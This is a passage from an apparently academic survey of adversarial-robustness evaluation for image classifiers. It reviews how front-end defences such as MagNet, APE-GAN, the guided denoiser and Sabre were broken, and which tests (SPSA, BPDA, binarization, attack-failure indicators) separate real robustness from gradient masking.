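MagNet did increase the mean size of the perturbation, measured as L2 distortion, from 1.64 to 2.25 (37%) on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 (50%) on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly, a distortion of 0.45 changes each CIFAR-10 pixel value by about two of the 255 brightness steps. The increase is evidence of a small real gain, but probably overstates it.

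Like accuracy under attack, the distortion is only an upper bound, because a gradient search can miss closer adversarial examples. The bound is probably fairly tight for the bare classifier, which the attack was designed for, but there are good reasons to think it is loose for MagNet. The attacker had to satisfy 32 reformers and an over-strict set of detectors, all with a margin, whereas a white-box attacker would only have to beat the defence actually in use. Carlini and Wagner also chose the number of autoencoders, the margin and the thresholds without tuning, and expected better choices to reduce the distortion. Some of the increase in distortion may also come from the detectors, in which case the reformer's cleaning contributed even less.

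### An oblivious attack on MagNet

MagNet turned out to be vulnerable even to attackers who didn't know it was there. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used the elastic-net attack, which adds a second penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

c · loss(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖² + β‖x′ − x‖₁.

The last term is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. After every gradient step, the attack cancels any pixel change smaller than β and shrinks the others by β, which concentrates the perturbation on the pixels that matter most to the classifier. When β = 0, the attack is the Carlini-Wagner attack.

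Lu and colleagues computed all their adversarial examples on the undefended classifier. The best elastic-net setting got 90.2% of MNIST images and 79.8% of CIFAR-10 images past MagNet. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 10% and 52%, respectively, at the best confidence level they tried.

The elastic-net attack made considerably larger changes in L2 distance. On MNIST, the mean was 2.80 for its best setting and 1.48 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Several of the sums of absolute changes printed for MNIST are smaller than the L2 distances for the same images, which is mathematically impossible, so it is hard to say how visible the changes were. Size alone doesn't explain the elastic-net attack's greater success, because raising the confidence of the Carlini-Wagner attack also enlarges its changes, and its success rate never exceeded 10%.

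Attempts to strengthen MagNet had mixed results. Adding two detectors cut the elastic-net attack's best success rate on MNIST from 90.2% to 55.6%. Widening the autoencoders from 3 to 256 filters raised the MNIST rate slightly, to 94.3%, and the CIFAR-10 rate from 79.8% to 93.7%, although it improved MagNet's defense against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Perhaps a larger autoencoder reproduces its input more faithfully, including the perturbation.

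Lu and colleagues trained their own copies of MagNet and couldn't reproduce its published robustness, even with help from Meng. On CIFAR-10 their copy failed against half of the Carlini-Wagner examples, while Meng and Chen had reported accuracy above 80% at every confidence level. The CIFAR-10 results may therefore reflect a weaker copy. The MNIST copy resisted the Carlini-Wagner attack well, so the elastic-net result there is more convincing. That result also means that MagNet's high scores depended on which oblivious attacks its designers had run, as well as on those attacks leaving out the front end.

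### APE-GAN

The generator in APE-GAN takes an adversarial image as input instead of random numbers and learns to return a natural-looking one. APE-GAN's designers trained it on FGSM examples and claimed it was robust against many attacks, including Carlini-Wagner.

Carlini and Wagner attacked the generator and the classifier together and succeeded on every image. Mean distortion rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. The 67% rise on CIFAR-10 is somewhat better evidence of a gain in robustness than MagNet's rise, because it is larger and because the attacker here had full access and no detectors to evade. However, the distortion found by a single attack is only an upper bound on the minimum needed to fool the classifier.

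The generator's failure resembles that of the 2014 autoencoder. When the generator cleaned the adversarial images, it moved them further from the originals and darkened faint lines in the digits. It had learned to undo FGSM perturbations computed on a classifier, but an attack computed through the generator found perturbations that the generator enlarged.

### The guided denoiser

The best-known defence of this kind is the ImageNet denoiser from Liao, Liang and colleagues' *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). They first tried a convolutional autoencoder with a bottleneck, then a U-Net, which has extra connections that carry fine detail from the encoder straight to the decoder. The U-Net outputs a correction, which the system adds to the image.

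Both networks learned to reduce pixel error. The U-Net's pictures were much closer to the clean originals, yet the classifier did far worse on them. Liao and colleagues attributed this to "error amplification", in which the little noise that remains grows from layer to layer until, near the classifier's output, it is almost as large as it would be without cleaning. Their final design therefore compares the classifier's raw scores instead of pixels.

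The table gives accuracy for an Inception v3 backbone, averaged over FGSM and a four-step version of it. Liao and colleagues computed the attacks on the backbone for the middle columns and on a different network, Inception v4, for the last two.

| Front end | Clean | Backbone, 4/255 | Backbone, 16/255 | Other network, 4/255 | Other network, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
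| bottleneck autoencoder, pixel loss | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% | 55.9% | 48.8% |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| U-Net, score loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The U-Net with the score loss lost one point of accuracy at a perturbation limit where the bare classifier lost 62 points. It also protected a ResNet it had not been trained with, and images from 250 classes missing from its training set. A version won the defence track of a competition at NIPS 2017, ahead of 106 other teams. The organisers tested every defence on the same 156 attacks, which the competing teams had submitted.

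The winning design's output images contained more pixel noise than the adversarial images it was given, which should have raised doubts about the word "denoiser". Liao and colleagues conclude that the network partly removes the perturbation and partly adds a new one that pushes the classifier back towards the right label. That can work well against a familiar attack. The training attacks were FGSM and its multi-step versions, computed on Inception v3 and two other networks, so the test attacks closely resembled them.

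All of the attacks left out the denoiser, and Liao and colleagues concede in a footnote that their "white-box" attacks should properly be called "oblivious".

In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) used the released code and trained weights to run standard PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. At 4/255, the smaller of the limits in the table, accuracy fell to 0%. The attack also succeeded every time when they chose the wrong label in advance. Uesato and colleagues had already reduced accuracy to 0% at 2/255 on their own reproduction of the defence.

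This is the clearest case for the view that the attacks had left the front end out. PGD needed no modification, so the gradients were informative and the denoiser wasn't masking them. The denoiser also gave no measurable robustness at that limit. The difference between 75% and 0% came entirely from whether the attacker's gradient included the denoiser.

### Whether attackers know the front end

Liao and colleagues, who designed one of these defences, reply that white-box attacks are less likely in practical systems, so defences against black-box attacks are more desirable. Meng and Chen, who designed another, likewise present the grey-box attacker as the one a defender can hope to stop.

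This argument has some merit. An attacker often can't download the weights of a deployed system, and the transfer tests by Kim and colleagues showed that hiding the weights makes a simple attack less effective.

But most of the tests didn't match the argument. An attacker who lacks the weights can still know, or guess, that a denoiser is in place. Athalye and Carlini point out that even the black-box setting allows this, since only the exact parameters are private. Liao and colleagues ran some attacks on a second network, without giving the attacker access to the backbone, but these attacks also left out the denoiser, so they don't test a grey-box attacker either.

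MagNet failed its first strong grey-box test almost completely. The extra work for the attacker was training 32 small autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who claims grey-box robustness train a copy of the defence and compute the attack on that copy, because a grey-box attacker can do better than transferring examples from the unprotected classifier.

Their result doesn't settle the question for every front end. MagNet's autoencoders are tiny, and Meng and Chen defined the attacker as knowing the autoencoders' architecture and training data. A large denoiser trained on private images would be harder to imitate, and the copy might be less faithful. Athalye and Carlini say only that, in their experience, schemes that fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail against black-box ones. For the guided denoiser, it remains a prediction that an attacker could succeed using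 a home-made copy.

### Cascaded autoencoders

A research group at Purdue University tested similar defences three years apart, once with attacks that left the front end out and once with attacks that included it. Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2018), in *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*, passed MNIST digits through a denoising autoencoder, then through the encoder of a second autoencoder, and gave the short code to a classifier trained on such codes. They used two single-step attacks, FGSM and a close variant. Averaged over perturbation limits from 0 to 0.5, accuracy under FGSM was 13.76% without a defence, 95.55% with the denoising autoencoder alone and 96.27% with both stages.

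The attacker in this study is "blind" to the autoencoders. The researchers omit the white-box case because they think an adversary is highly unlikely to know so much. They also say that Gu and Rigazio used autoencoders to remove Gaussian noise but did not explore adversarial attacks. In fact, Gu and Rigazio cleaned adversarial digits with autoencoders, then successfully attacked the autoencoder and classifier stacked together.

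The scores can't reflect true robustness over the whole range. At a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel of every digit the same medium grey. The system has to give these identical pictures the same label, so its true robust accuracy is at most about 11%, the share of the most common digit. An average of 96% is hard to reconcile with a score that low at the top of the range.

Accuracy was also much lower when the examples came from a classifier with a different architecture, at 78.37% for the denoising autoencoder alone. That autoencoder had trained on FGSM examples from the first architecture and seems to have learned the pattern of those particular perturbations.

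*Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression* (Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal, 2021) does run the attack through the autoencoders. The CIFAR-10 results below compare adversarial examples computed on the classifier alone with examples computed through the defence. PGD could change each image by an L2 distance of at most 0.25, and the Carlini-Wagner attack had no limit.

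| Defence | Clean | PGD on bare classifier | PGD through defence | Carlini-Wagner on bare classifier | Carlini-Wagner through defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.44% | 39.47% | – | 6.29% | – |
| denoising autoencoder | 88.59% | 85.92% | 57.00% | 87.80% | 7.35% |
| both stages | 84.66% | 83.89% | 61.97% | 84.27% | 9.01% |

Nearly all the apparent robustness disappears under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The remaining 7% to 9% accuracy is probably an artefact, because it rises with the error rate on clean images, as it would if the attack caused some already misclassified images to be classified correctly. As in other tests with no limit on distortion, these accuracies don't show whether the defence increased the distortion an attack needs to succeed.

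The PGD columns are more informative. Both defences did better than the bare classifier, by 18 and 23 points, even when the gradient passed through them. Some of this could be a real but modest gain, like those suggested by the distortions for MagNet and APE-GAN. It could also be mild gradient masking, which PGD alone can't rule out.

Mahfuz and colleagues concede that each of their defences fails against an attacker who knows which one is in use. Like Meng and Chen, they respond by choosing at random, in their case among several defences and no defence at all. They also propose a measure of how much an attack weakens when the defender switches. The Carlini-Wagner attack on the two-stage defence lowers the defence's accuracy by 75.65 points, but the same images lower the bare classifier's accuracy by only 0.41 points, so the measure comes to 99.46%. This shows that these examples don't transfer,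 but not that an attacker couldn't make ones that do, because the attack could stop as soon as it fooled the two-stage defence.

The evaluation did include attacks on several defences at once, which averaged the gradients. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD against all five options left accuracy between 71% and 84%, or an expected 79.4% if the defender picks one of the five at random. PGD against the bare classifier alone gives the same expected accuracy. The best perturbation against all five must do at least as much damage on average as one aimed at a single option, and should do more. The attack on all five did no more damage, which suggests that averaging the gradients was a poor way to search. It may also be that no single perturbation within such a small limit fools many of the options, since they differ more from one another than MagNet's autoencoders did.

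### Object detection in 2025

Some researchers still test these defenses with attacks that leave out the front end. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, placed a small convolutional autoencoder before YOLOv5, a network that finds objects in a picture and draws boxes around them. They trained the autoencoder on clean photographs of vehicles and tested the system on 999 others.

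Their attack adds Perlin noise, a smooth random texture common in computer graphics. They fixed its settings in advance and computed no gradients through the autoencoder or YOLOv5. By the definition used here, the result is closer to ordinary image corruption than to an adversarial example, because they did not search for a perturbation that would cause errors.

Even so, the autoencoder hardly helped. The noise reduced mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding objects and placing the boxes correctly, from 0.289 to 0.164. The autoencoder raised it to 0.170, recovering about 5% of the loss. On a lenient version of the score, which accepts a box that overlaps the true one by half, the autoencoder recovered about 14%. On a stricter version, it lowered the score from 0.168 to 0.160, which Song and colleagues attribute to fine detail lost in reconstruction. They acknowledge that they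 tested neither gradient-based attacks nor an attacker who knows about the autoencoder. They also give no score for clean photographs passed through the autoencoder, so its effect on detection when nobody is attacking remains unknown.

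## Which tests separate robustness from gradient masking

A score under one attack can't distinguish between the three explanations of a front end's success, so researchers run several attacks on the same system and compare the results. If the gradients are useful, the attacks should rank in a predictable order of strength. If they don't, at least one attack isn't working properly.

### Signs of masked gradients

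Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defense may be masking gradients: a one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one; a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one; an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images; random search finds errors that gradient attacks missed; and raising the perturbation limit ε doesn't make the attack more successful.

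An attacker with more options should never do worse, so if one does, the defense may be masking gradients. An iterative attack could start from the one-step attack's perturbation, a white-box attacker could run any black-box attack, and a larger perturbation limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not identify every case of masking.

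The table covers their five signs, with black-box attacks split into two kinds, and four other common tests.

| Test | Real robustness predicts | Masking predicts | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step against many steps | PGD does at least as much damage as FGSM | FGSM may do more | Both may follow the same useless gradient |
| Transfer against white-box | White-box attacks do more damage | Transferred examples may do more | The substitute may be a poor copy of the target |
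| Queries against white-box | White-box attacks do at least as much damage | Query attacks do more | Random choices in the defence, or too few queries, can stop the query attack |
| No limit on the perturbation | Accuracy falls to 0% | Some images survive | The attack's steps may be too few or too small |
| Random search within ε | It finds nothing that PGD missed | It finds errors that PGD missed | It seldom finds anything, even on fragile models |
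| Larger ε | Accuracy falls steadily | Accuracy falls slowly or levels off | The attack may not use the extra room |
| More steps and restarts | Accuracy soon settles | It keeps falling, or settles too high | Every run can get stuck in the same way |
| Gradient size | Gradients may be small but are not zero | Gradients may be zero, undefined or very uneven | Gradients of normal size can point the wrong way |
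| Finite differences | The gradient roughly predicts the change over a distance ε | It predicts the change badly | Any curved function causes some disagreement |
| Replaced or bypassed derivative | The exact gradient works best | The replacement does much more damage | The replacement may be worse than the exact derivative |

Evidence of gradient masking can appear in a defence's own published figures. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its white-box attack, but examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model reduced accuracy to 67%, which showed that the white-box attack was missing adversarial examples.

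Random search is at the other extreme, because its failure is almost no evidence of robustness. In a linear model whose n weights all have the same size m, the worst perturbation within the limit ε changes the output by εmn, while adding or subtracting ε at random typically changes it by εm√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the random change is about 1/55 of the worst case. The best of 100,000 random tries would reach only about 8% of it. Random search therefore succeeds only on images that a good attack could break with a small fraction of the limit, so if it succeeds where PGD failed, PGD is working very poorly.

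Tests with a large or unlimited ε need a large enough step size. Ten PGD steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 20/255, so an attack at ε = 1 may fail because it cannot move pixels far enough. The number of steps also matters at ordinary values of ε. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-examined a defence made of several classifiers, which its designers had tested with only ten PGD steps. Accuracy was 48% under that attack and 0% with 100 steps.

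### Comparing the gradient with finite differences

A finite-difference test compares two estimates of how the loss L changes along a direction v:

vᵀ∇L(x) and [L(x + av) − L(x − av)] / (2a).

The first uses the gradient and the second only runs the model. If v has entries of +1 and −1, a is how much each pixel value changes.

When a is very small, this test checks the gradient code. The two numbers should agree unless the system contains a step such as rounding, behaves randomly, or has a bug in its derivative. If a is too small, arithmetic rounding errors hide the difference. When a is close to ε, the test checks whether a correct gradient is useful over the distance an attacker can cover.

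The front end f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x) passes the first check and fails the second. At x = 0.8 its derivative is −1.63, and a finite difference with a = 0.0001 also gives −1.63. With a = 8/255 the finite difference is 1.00. Automatic differentiation computes the derivative correctly, but the average slope over the larger interval is 1, the same slope that BPDA uses when it approximates the front end with the identity.

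Disagreement at the larger distance doesn't prove masking, because ordinary networks are also curved. A sensible control is to run the same test on the backbone alone and check whether adding the front end makes the agreement much worse.

### Why the tests are one-sided

If a second attack finds an adversarial example within ε for an image on which the first attack failed, the first attack was inadequate for that image and the robust accuracy measured with it was too high. No later result can change that conclusion. If the second attack finds no such example, true robust accuracy could still be anywhere between zero and the lower of the two scores. As Athalye and colleagues put it, a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one way past the defence.

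Every attack in a set may fail, each for a different reason. Transferred examples may fail because the substitute model is too different from the target. Uesato and colleagues point out that even a perfect search on the substitute may not find an example that fools the target, so more computation doesn't help. A query attack may fail because the defence is randomised, as in the ensembles that Boytsov and colleagues built. BPDA may fail because the substitute derivative is poor. Athalye and colleagues' BPDA attack on Defense-GAN succeeded on only 45% of images, although they had also shown that the defence's generator could produce adversarial examples.

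A positive sign doesn't identify the cause, either. A query attack may beat PGD because of masked gradients, a badly chosen step size or a programming error. A positive sign also doesn't always reveal an adversarial example within the perturbation limit. Pintor and colleagues ran AutoPGD, the self-tuning form of PGD in AutoAttack, without a limit on six models published as robust. It failed on some of the ten images they tried for each model, and they conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. The failures show that AutoPGD can get stuck on these models, but not that it missed any adversarial examples at 8/255, where it has less distance to cover and fewer places to get stuck.

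A successful attack also has to be valid. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes an attack whose code let perturbations reach 160/255 when the limit was 8/255. When the limit was enforced, the defence kept some robustness. An evaluator should therefore remeasure every final perturbation and test the final image on the unmodified system.

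Scoring each attack separately can also overstate robustness. If two attacks each leave 50% accuracy but succeed on different images, the true robust accuracy is 0%, but a report of only the lowest single-attack accuracy would show 50%.

### What SPSA found

SPSA is a useful query attack here because it estimates gradients from changes in the loss over random finite steps. It can still find a good attack direction when the front end's derivative at a point is zero or misleading.

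Uesato and colleagues compared SPSA, a gradient-free attack, with the attacks that the defenses' designers had used. One target was PixelDefend, which replaces an image with a nearby one that a generative model considers more probable. The table also includes JPEG compression, the guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues, and, as a control, an adversarially trained classifier without a front end.

| System | Dataset and limit | Earlier attack | Accuracy | Stronger or alternative attack | Accuracy |
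|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | transfer from backbone | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | transfer from backbone | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | transfer from backbone | 75% | PGD through the whole system | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

SPSA was necessary against JPEG compression, which has no useful derivative, and against PixelDefend, whose long search makes gradients vanish. The guided denoiser is differentiable, so Uesato and colleagues didn't need SPSA against it, and its fall to 0% isn't evidence of masking.

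Athalye and colleagues provide some independent support for the PixelDefend result. They attacked their own implementation with BPDA and measured 9% accuracy, compared with the 46% PixelDefend's designers had claimed. Their implementation differs from the one Uesato and colleagues used, so the close agreement between the two teams' results may be partly luck. Still, BPDA and SPSA work around masked gradients in unrelated ways, and both removed most of the apparent robustness. Uesato and colleagues add that attacking PixelDefend with SPSA takes so much computation that a longer run might well find more errors.

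The last row shows what to expect when gradients are good. SPSA did slightly less damage than PGD, and it succeeded where PGD had failed in only 0.2% of cases. Uesato and colleagues included this classifier because training against PGD could in principle produce a network that masks its gradients, and they call the result far from conclusive. Without such a control, a weak SPSA result would be hard to interpret, since the model might be robust or the evaluator might have given the attack too few queries.

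### Sabre

BPDA is usually used to expose gradient masking, but it seems to have caused masking in the evaluation of Sabre (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024), a defence that filters an image and then reconstructs it before classification. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini argues that the published evaluation already contained clear signs of masking, and he traces them to a bug in the evaluation code.

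According to Carlini, Sabre's code wrapped the front end in BPDA even though the front end was differentiable. The attack therefore followed an approximate gradient when an exact and much better one was available. He changed one line of Sabre's original repository, and its robust accuracy fell to 0%.

In response, Sabre was modified to include a component that its paper had not described. Carlini found a second bug in the new version and changed one more line. After his paper first appeared, Sabre was changed again, and he broke that third version too.

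This account comes from one side of the dispute, but its main claim is unusually easy to check because it concerns single lines of code. A new component in a modified version might make Sabre more robust, but it could not validate a score that the published version got from a faulty attack. Athalye and colleagues recommend a new adaptive attack after every change to a defence, and compare the final attack to evaluating a model on its test data.

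Two results give reason to test a differentiable autoencoder with both the exact gradient and BPDA. The exact gradient broke Sabre, and BPDA broke the near-identity denoiser of Boytsov and colleagues. Each defense would have seemed robust if evaluated with only the other attack.

### Planting an adversarial example

The comparisons so far reveal a weak attack only if the evaluator has a better one. The binarization test, introduced by Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, removes this requirement by giving the attack a problem known to have a solution. For one clean image x, the test works as follows.

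1. Draw random images well inside the limit around x, and others at a distance of exactly ε.
2. Run them all through the defended network up to its last layer and record the resulting features.
3. Train a new linear last layer to give x and the inner images one label and the boundary images another. If it separates them perfectly, every boundary image is an adversarial example for x. If it can't, skip this x.
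4. Run the original attack on the new two-class model, starting from x, and record whether it finds an adversarial example.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack. If random search does nearly as well, the planted examples are too easy to find and the score means little. An evaluator can make the test harder by adding more inner images or by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted examples.

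They applied the test to 13 published defences, all of them breakable, and 11 of the original evaluations failed it. In the evaluation of a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack found an adversarial example in only 4% of the test cases. The evaluation code had left batch normalisation in training mode, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. Freezing that layer and using 75 PGD steps instead of 20 raised the attack's success rate on the test to 100% and reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

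Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. In one, the attack pushed images away from the label the classifier predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistake on misclassified images. The test can't detect this flaw because its two-class model always classifies the clean image correctly. In the other, random search already succeeded in more than 75% of the test's cases, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

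The opposite error occurred for four defences, where the improved attack broke the defence but still failed the test. A low score is therefore a good reason to distrust a high accuracy, but it doesn't invalidate the adversarial examples that the attack has found.

When the defence is a front end, the test leaves the autoencoder unchanged. The attack faces the same Jacobian through it as before, so derivatives that mislead the attack on the real system should mislead it here too. But a front end that removes most random perturbations would give the inner and boundary images almost the same features. The new last layer might then be unable to separate them, and the test would skip those images. The test should work best on autoencoders that reproduce their input closely, and may reveal little about one with a very narrow bottleneck.

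### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues look at the attack's own records instead. They define six indicators, each with a remedy.

| Indicator | When it fires | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average very close to the image | EOT, or averaging over small random perturbations |
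| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless point | Keep the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The example fools the substitute but not the real system | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
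| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss that the attack optimises |

An evaluator checks the first two indicators on a few images before running the attack, since either problem would make a full run pointless. The evaluator checks the next three after the attack, and the last one if the attack still fails and no other indicator has been triggered.

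The third indicator detects attacks that return the last point they reached, even if an earlier one fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of all four of the most widely used Python attack libraries.

One test case was a front end that applied JPEG compression. Its designers had reported 74% accuracy on adversarial examples that were computed on the undefended network and then compressed. The transfer-failure indicator fired on 78% of the images. When the attack used the real compression in the forward pass and BPDA in the backward pass, accuracy fell to about 1%. A ready-made AutoPGD attack on the undefended network had left accuracy between 51% and 70%, depending on its loss function, so using a stronger attack without including the compression wasn't enough.

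The indicators were chosen to detect known failures and are less suited to a smooth front end with misleading gradients. The denoiser of Boytsov and colleagues had non-zero gradients, so the first indicator would not have flagged it. The last one probably would have, because the attack still failed on some images at ε = 1. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can fix known problems but can't show that a program has no bugs.

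### How researchers check for masking now

Researchers now routinely check gradient attacks against SPSA. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples, are more robust than ordinary neural networks even without adversarial training. Masked gradients could produce the same finding, so Yadav and colleagues ran SPSA alongside AutoPGD, citing the advice of Athalye and colleagues.

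Others try to prevent gradient masking by design. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) add a module called A3 that rescales the values passing through a classifier. A3 sits inside the classifier rather than in front of it, but it raises the same issue. An earlier method of this type kept only the largest values, which later proved to obfuscate gradients, so A3 uses a differentiable mask instead.

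Their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of 8/255, show why a differentiable design still needs to be tested with a second attack. All the models below had adversarial training. CAS and CIFS are earlier modules that suppress some of the network's channels.

| Model | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| no module | 47.51% | 44.28% | 3.23 |
| with CAS | 48.93% | 43.40% | 5.53 |
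| with CIFS | 49.45% | 43.65% | 5.80 |
| with A3 | 57.01% | 47.28% | 9.73 |

A3 raises accuracy by 9.5 points when tested with PGD, but by only 3.0 points with AutoAttack. CAS and CIFS seem to help slightly under PGD but lower accuracy under AutoAttack.

With A3, PGD missed adversarial examples for nearly 10% of images, about three times as many as for the network without a module. Mild gradient masking could explain the larger gap between PGD and AutoAttack, but AutoAttack also uses other loss functions, which may suit this model better. The mask's temperature of 0.1 may contribute to gradient masking because it makes the mask almost a step function. When the mask's input is 1 away from the switching point, its derivative is only about 0.0005. This would block only part of the gradient, which can still pass through the values that the mask rescales. The remaining 3 points may be real, though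 AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tries to combine white-box and black-box methods in one attack, for the setting where an attack may change only a few pixels but can change those a lot. The usual test for this setting runs two white-box attacks and one black-box attack, and the paper examines why it needs both kinds. It measures which information from the gradient is reliable and builds a random search around it. The search uses the gradient to propose changes and the actual loss to decide whether to keep them, so a misleading gradient wastes queries but can't undo the attack's progress. The same idea should be useful against front ends with a misleading Jacobian, although the experiments cover only classifiers without such a front end.

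Automated screening before an attack is a newer and less established approach. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, describes a package that looks for masking with the first-order stationarity condition. For a maximum-norm limit, and ignoring the allowed range of pixel values, this is

c(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x)ᵀg,

where x′ is the attack's final image and g is the loss gradient there. It measures how much more the loss could rise within the limit if the gradient at x′ held everywhere. A value near zero means that the attack has converged as far as the gradient can show. A large value means that it stopped too early or, as with PGD on the sine front end, keeps jumping back and forth.

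A vanished gradient also gives c = 0, so an attack on a completely masked model can appear to have converged perfectly. Talluri reports that the screening was right in 92% of the cases it flagged, but this figure doesn't measure how many masked models it missed. The figure comes from a preprint by the package's own developer. Talluri also cites a 2025 paper that found that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings, so each trained model needs checking even if the defence has a good reputation.

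### An order of tests for a differentiable autoencoder

For an autoencoder with ordinary differentiable layers and no randomness, it makes sense to start with tests that take little compute and could immediately show whether it makes the classifier robust or only masks gradients.

1. **Check the system and its gradient.** Switch off dropout, freeze batch normalisation, and run the same image twice to confirm that the output is identical. Compare the gradient with finite differences at a very small step, and look for zero or undefined values. An error here would spoil most of the later results.

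2. **Run PGD through the autoencoder and backbone together.** Use the exact gradient, at least 100 steps and several random starts, and keep the best point from each run. Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. If it ends near zero, the system isn't robust at this limit and the evaluator can stop. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder of Kim and colleagues would have gone no further.

3. **Increase ε up to the full pixel range.** Enlarge the steps to match. Accuracy should fall steadily and reach zero, and if it doesn't, change the attack's loss function or step size before trusting any result at the usual limit.

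4. **Replace the autoencoder's derivative.** Take the backbone's gradient at the reconstruction f(x), then at the input x, and test every image on the real system. This costs about as much as PGD and would have exposed both the structure-to-signal autoencoder and the near-identity denoiser. If the bottleneck is narrow, also train a smoother network to imitate the autoencoder and use its derivative.

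5. **Transfer examples from other models.** Use the bare backbone and several copies of the whole system, trained separately. Search for examples that fool all the copies at once, as Carlini and Wagner did against MagNet, because examples made for a single copy often fail on another.

6. **Run query attacks.** Try both SPSA and Square on a few hundred images that survived the earlier attacks. They come late because of their cost. SPSA with 128 random directions per step and 100 steps needs 25,600 runs of the system for each image. Run the same attacks with the same number of queries on the backbone alone and on an adversarially trained classifier, to see whether they work at all and whether the front end makes a difference.

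7. **Test the attacks with planted examples.** If accuracy is still high, apply the binarization test to the strongest attack. A score below 0.95 means going back to improve the attack. If the test has to skip many images, report how many.

8. **Combine the results image by image.** Measure each perturbation again, confirm that the unmodified system makes the error, and count an image as correct only if every attack failed on it. Report that share as an upper bound, next to the figure for the backbone under the same attacks.

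## Front ends that are random, iterative or quantised

The tests for a plain autoencoder assume that the attacker can easily compute the exact gradient and that the system gives the same output every time it sees the same input. Some front ends break these assumptions. A purifier that draws fresh noise has a different gradient on every run. Computing the gradient through a purifier that takes hundreds of steps may need more memory than a graphics card has. A compressor that rounds its code has no useful derivative at the rounding step. An attack on such a system may fail because the system is robust, or because the attacker ran out of memory, time or random samples.

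### Defense-GAN and PixelDefend

Both of these defences were among those from ICLR 2018 that Athalye and colleagues re-examined. Defense-GAN uses a GAN generator G, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image. Given an input x, it searches for

z* = argmin over z of ‖G(z) − x‖²

by gradient descent from several random starting points, then passes G(z*) to the backbone. The backbone only ever receives the generator's closest imitation of the input, so a perturbation that the generator can't reproduce should never reach it.

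Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect search would return these images unchanged and the backbone would misclassify them, so the defence fails in principle. The real search is imperfect and doesn't return them exactly, so the researchers also tried BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images. The attack may have failed on the other 55% because the search is imprecise, which nobody intended as a protection.

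PixelDefend uses a generative model that predicts each colour value of an image from the values before it. It goes through the image in order and replaces each value with the most probable one within a fixed distance of the original. A CIFAR-10 image requires 3,072 of these choices in sequence, and picking the most probable value has no useful derivative. BPDA and SPSA attacks each reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%, compared with the 46% its designers had claimed.

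### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from images a little at a time. To purify an image x, the system first adds noise,

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. It then works backwards. In the discrete version of the model, each step computes

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t z.

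The network ε_θ estimates the noise in the current image, α_t sets how much of it the step removes, and σ_t z is a small amount of fresh noise. A continuous version solves a stochastic differential equation instead. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) places the continuous version before an ordinary classifier.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images grow more alike as the noise increases. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that the purified image may still change class, because heavy noise also destroys the image's content. Designers therefore stop adding noise partway.

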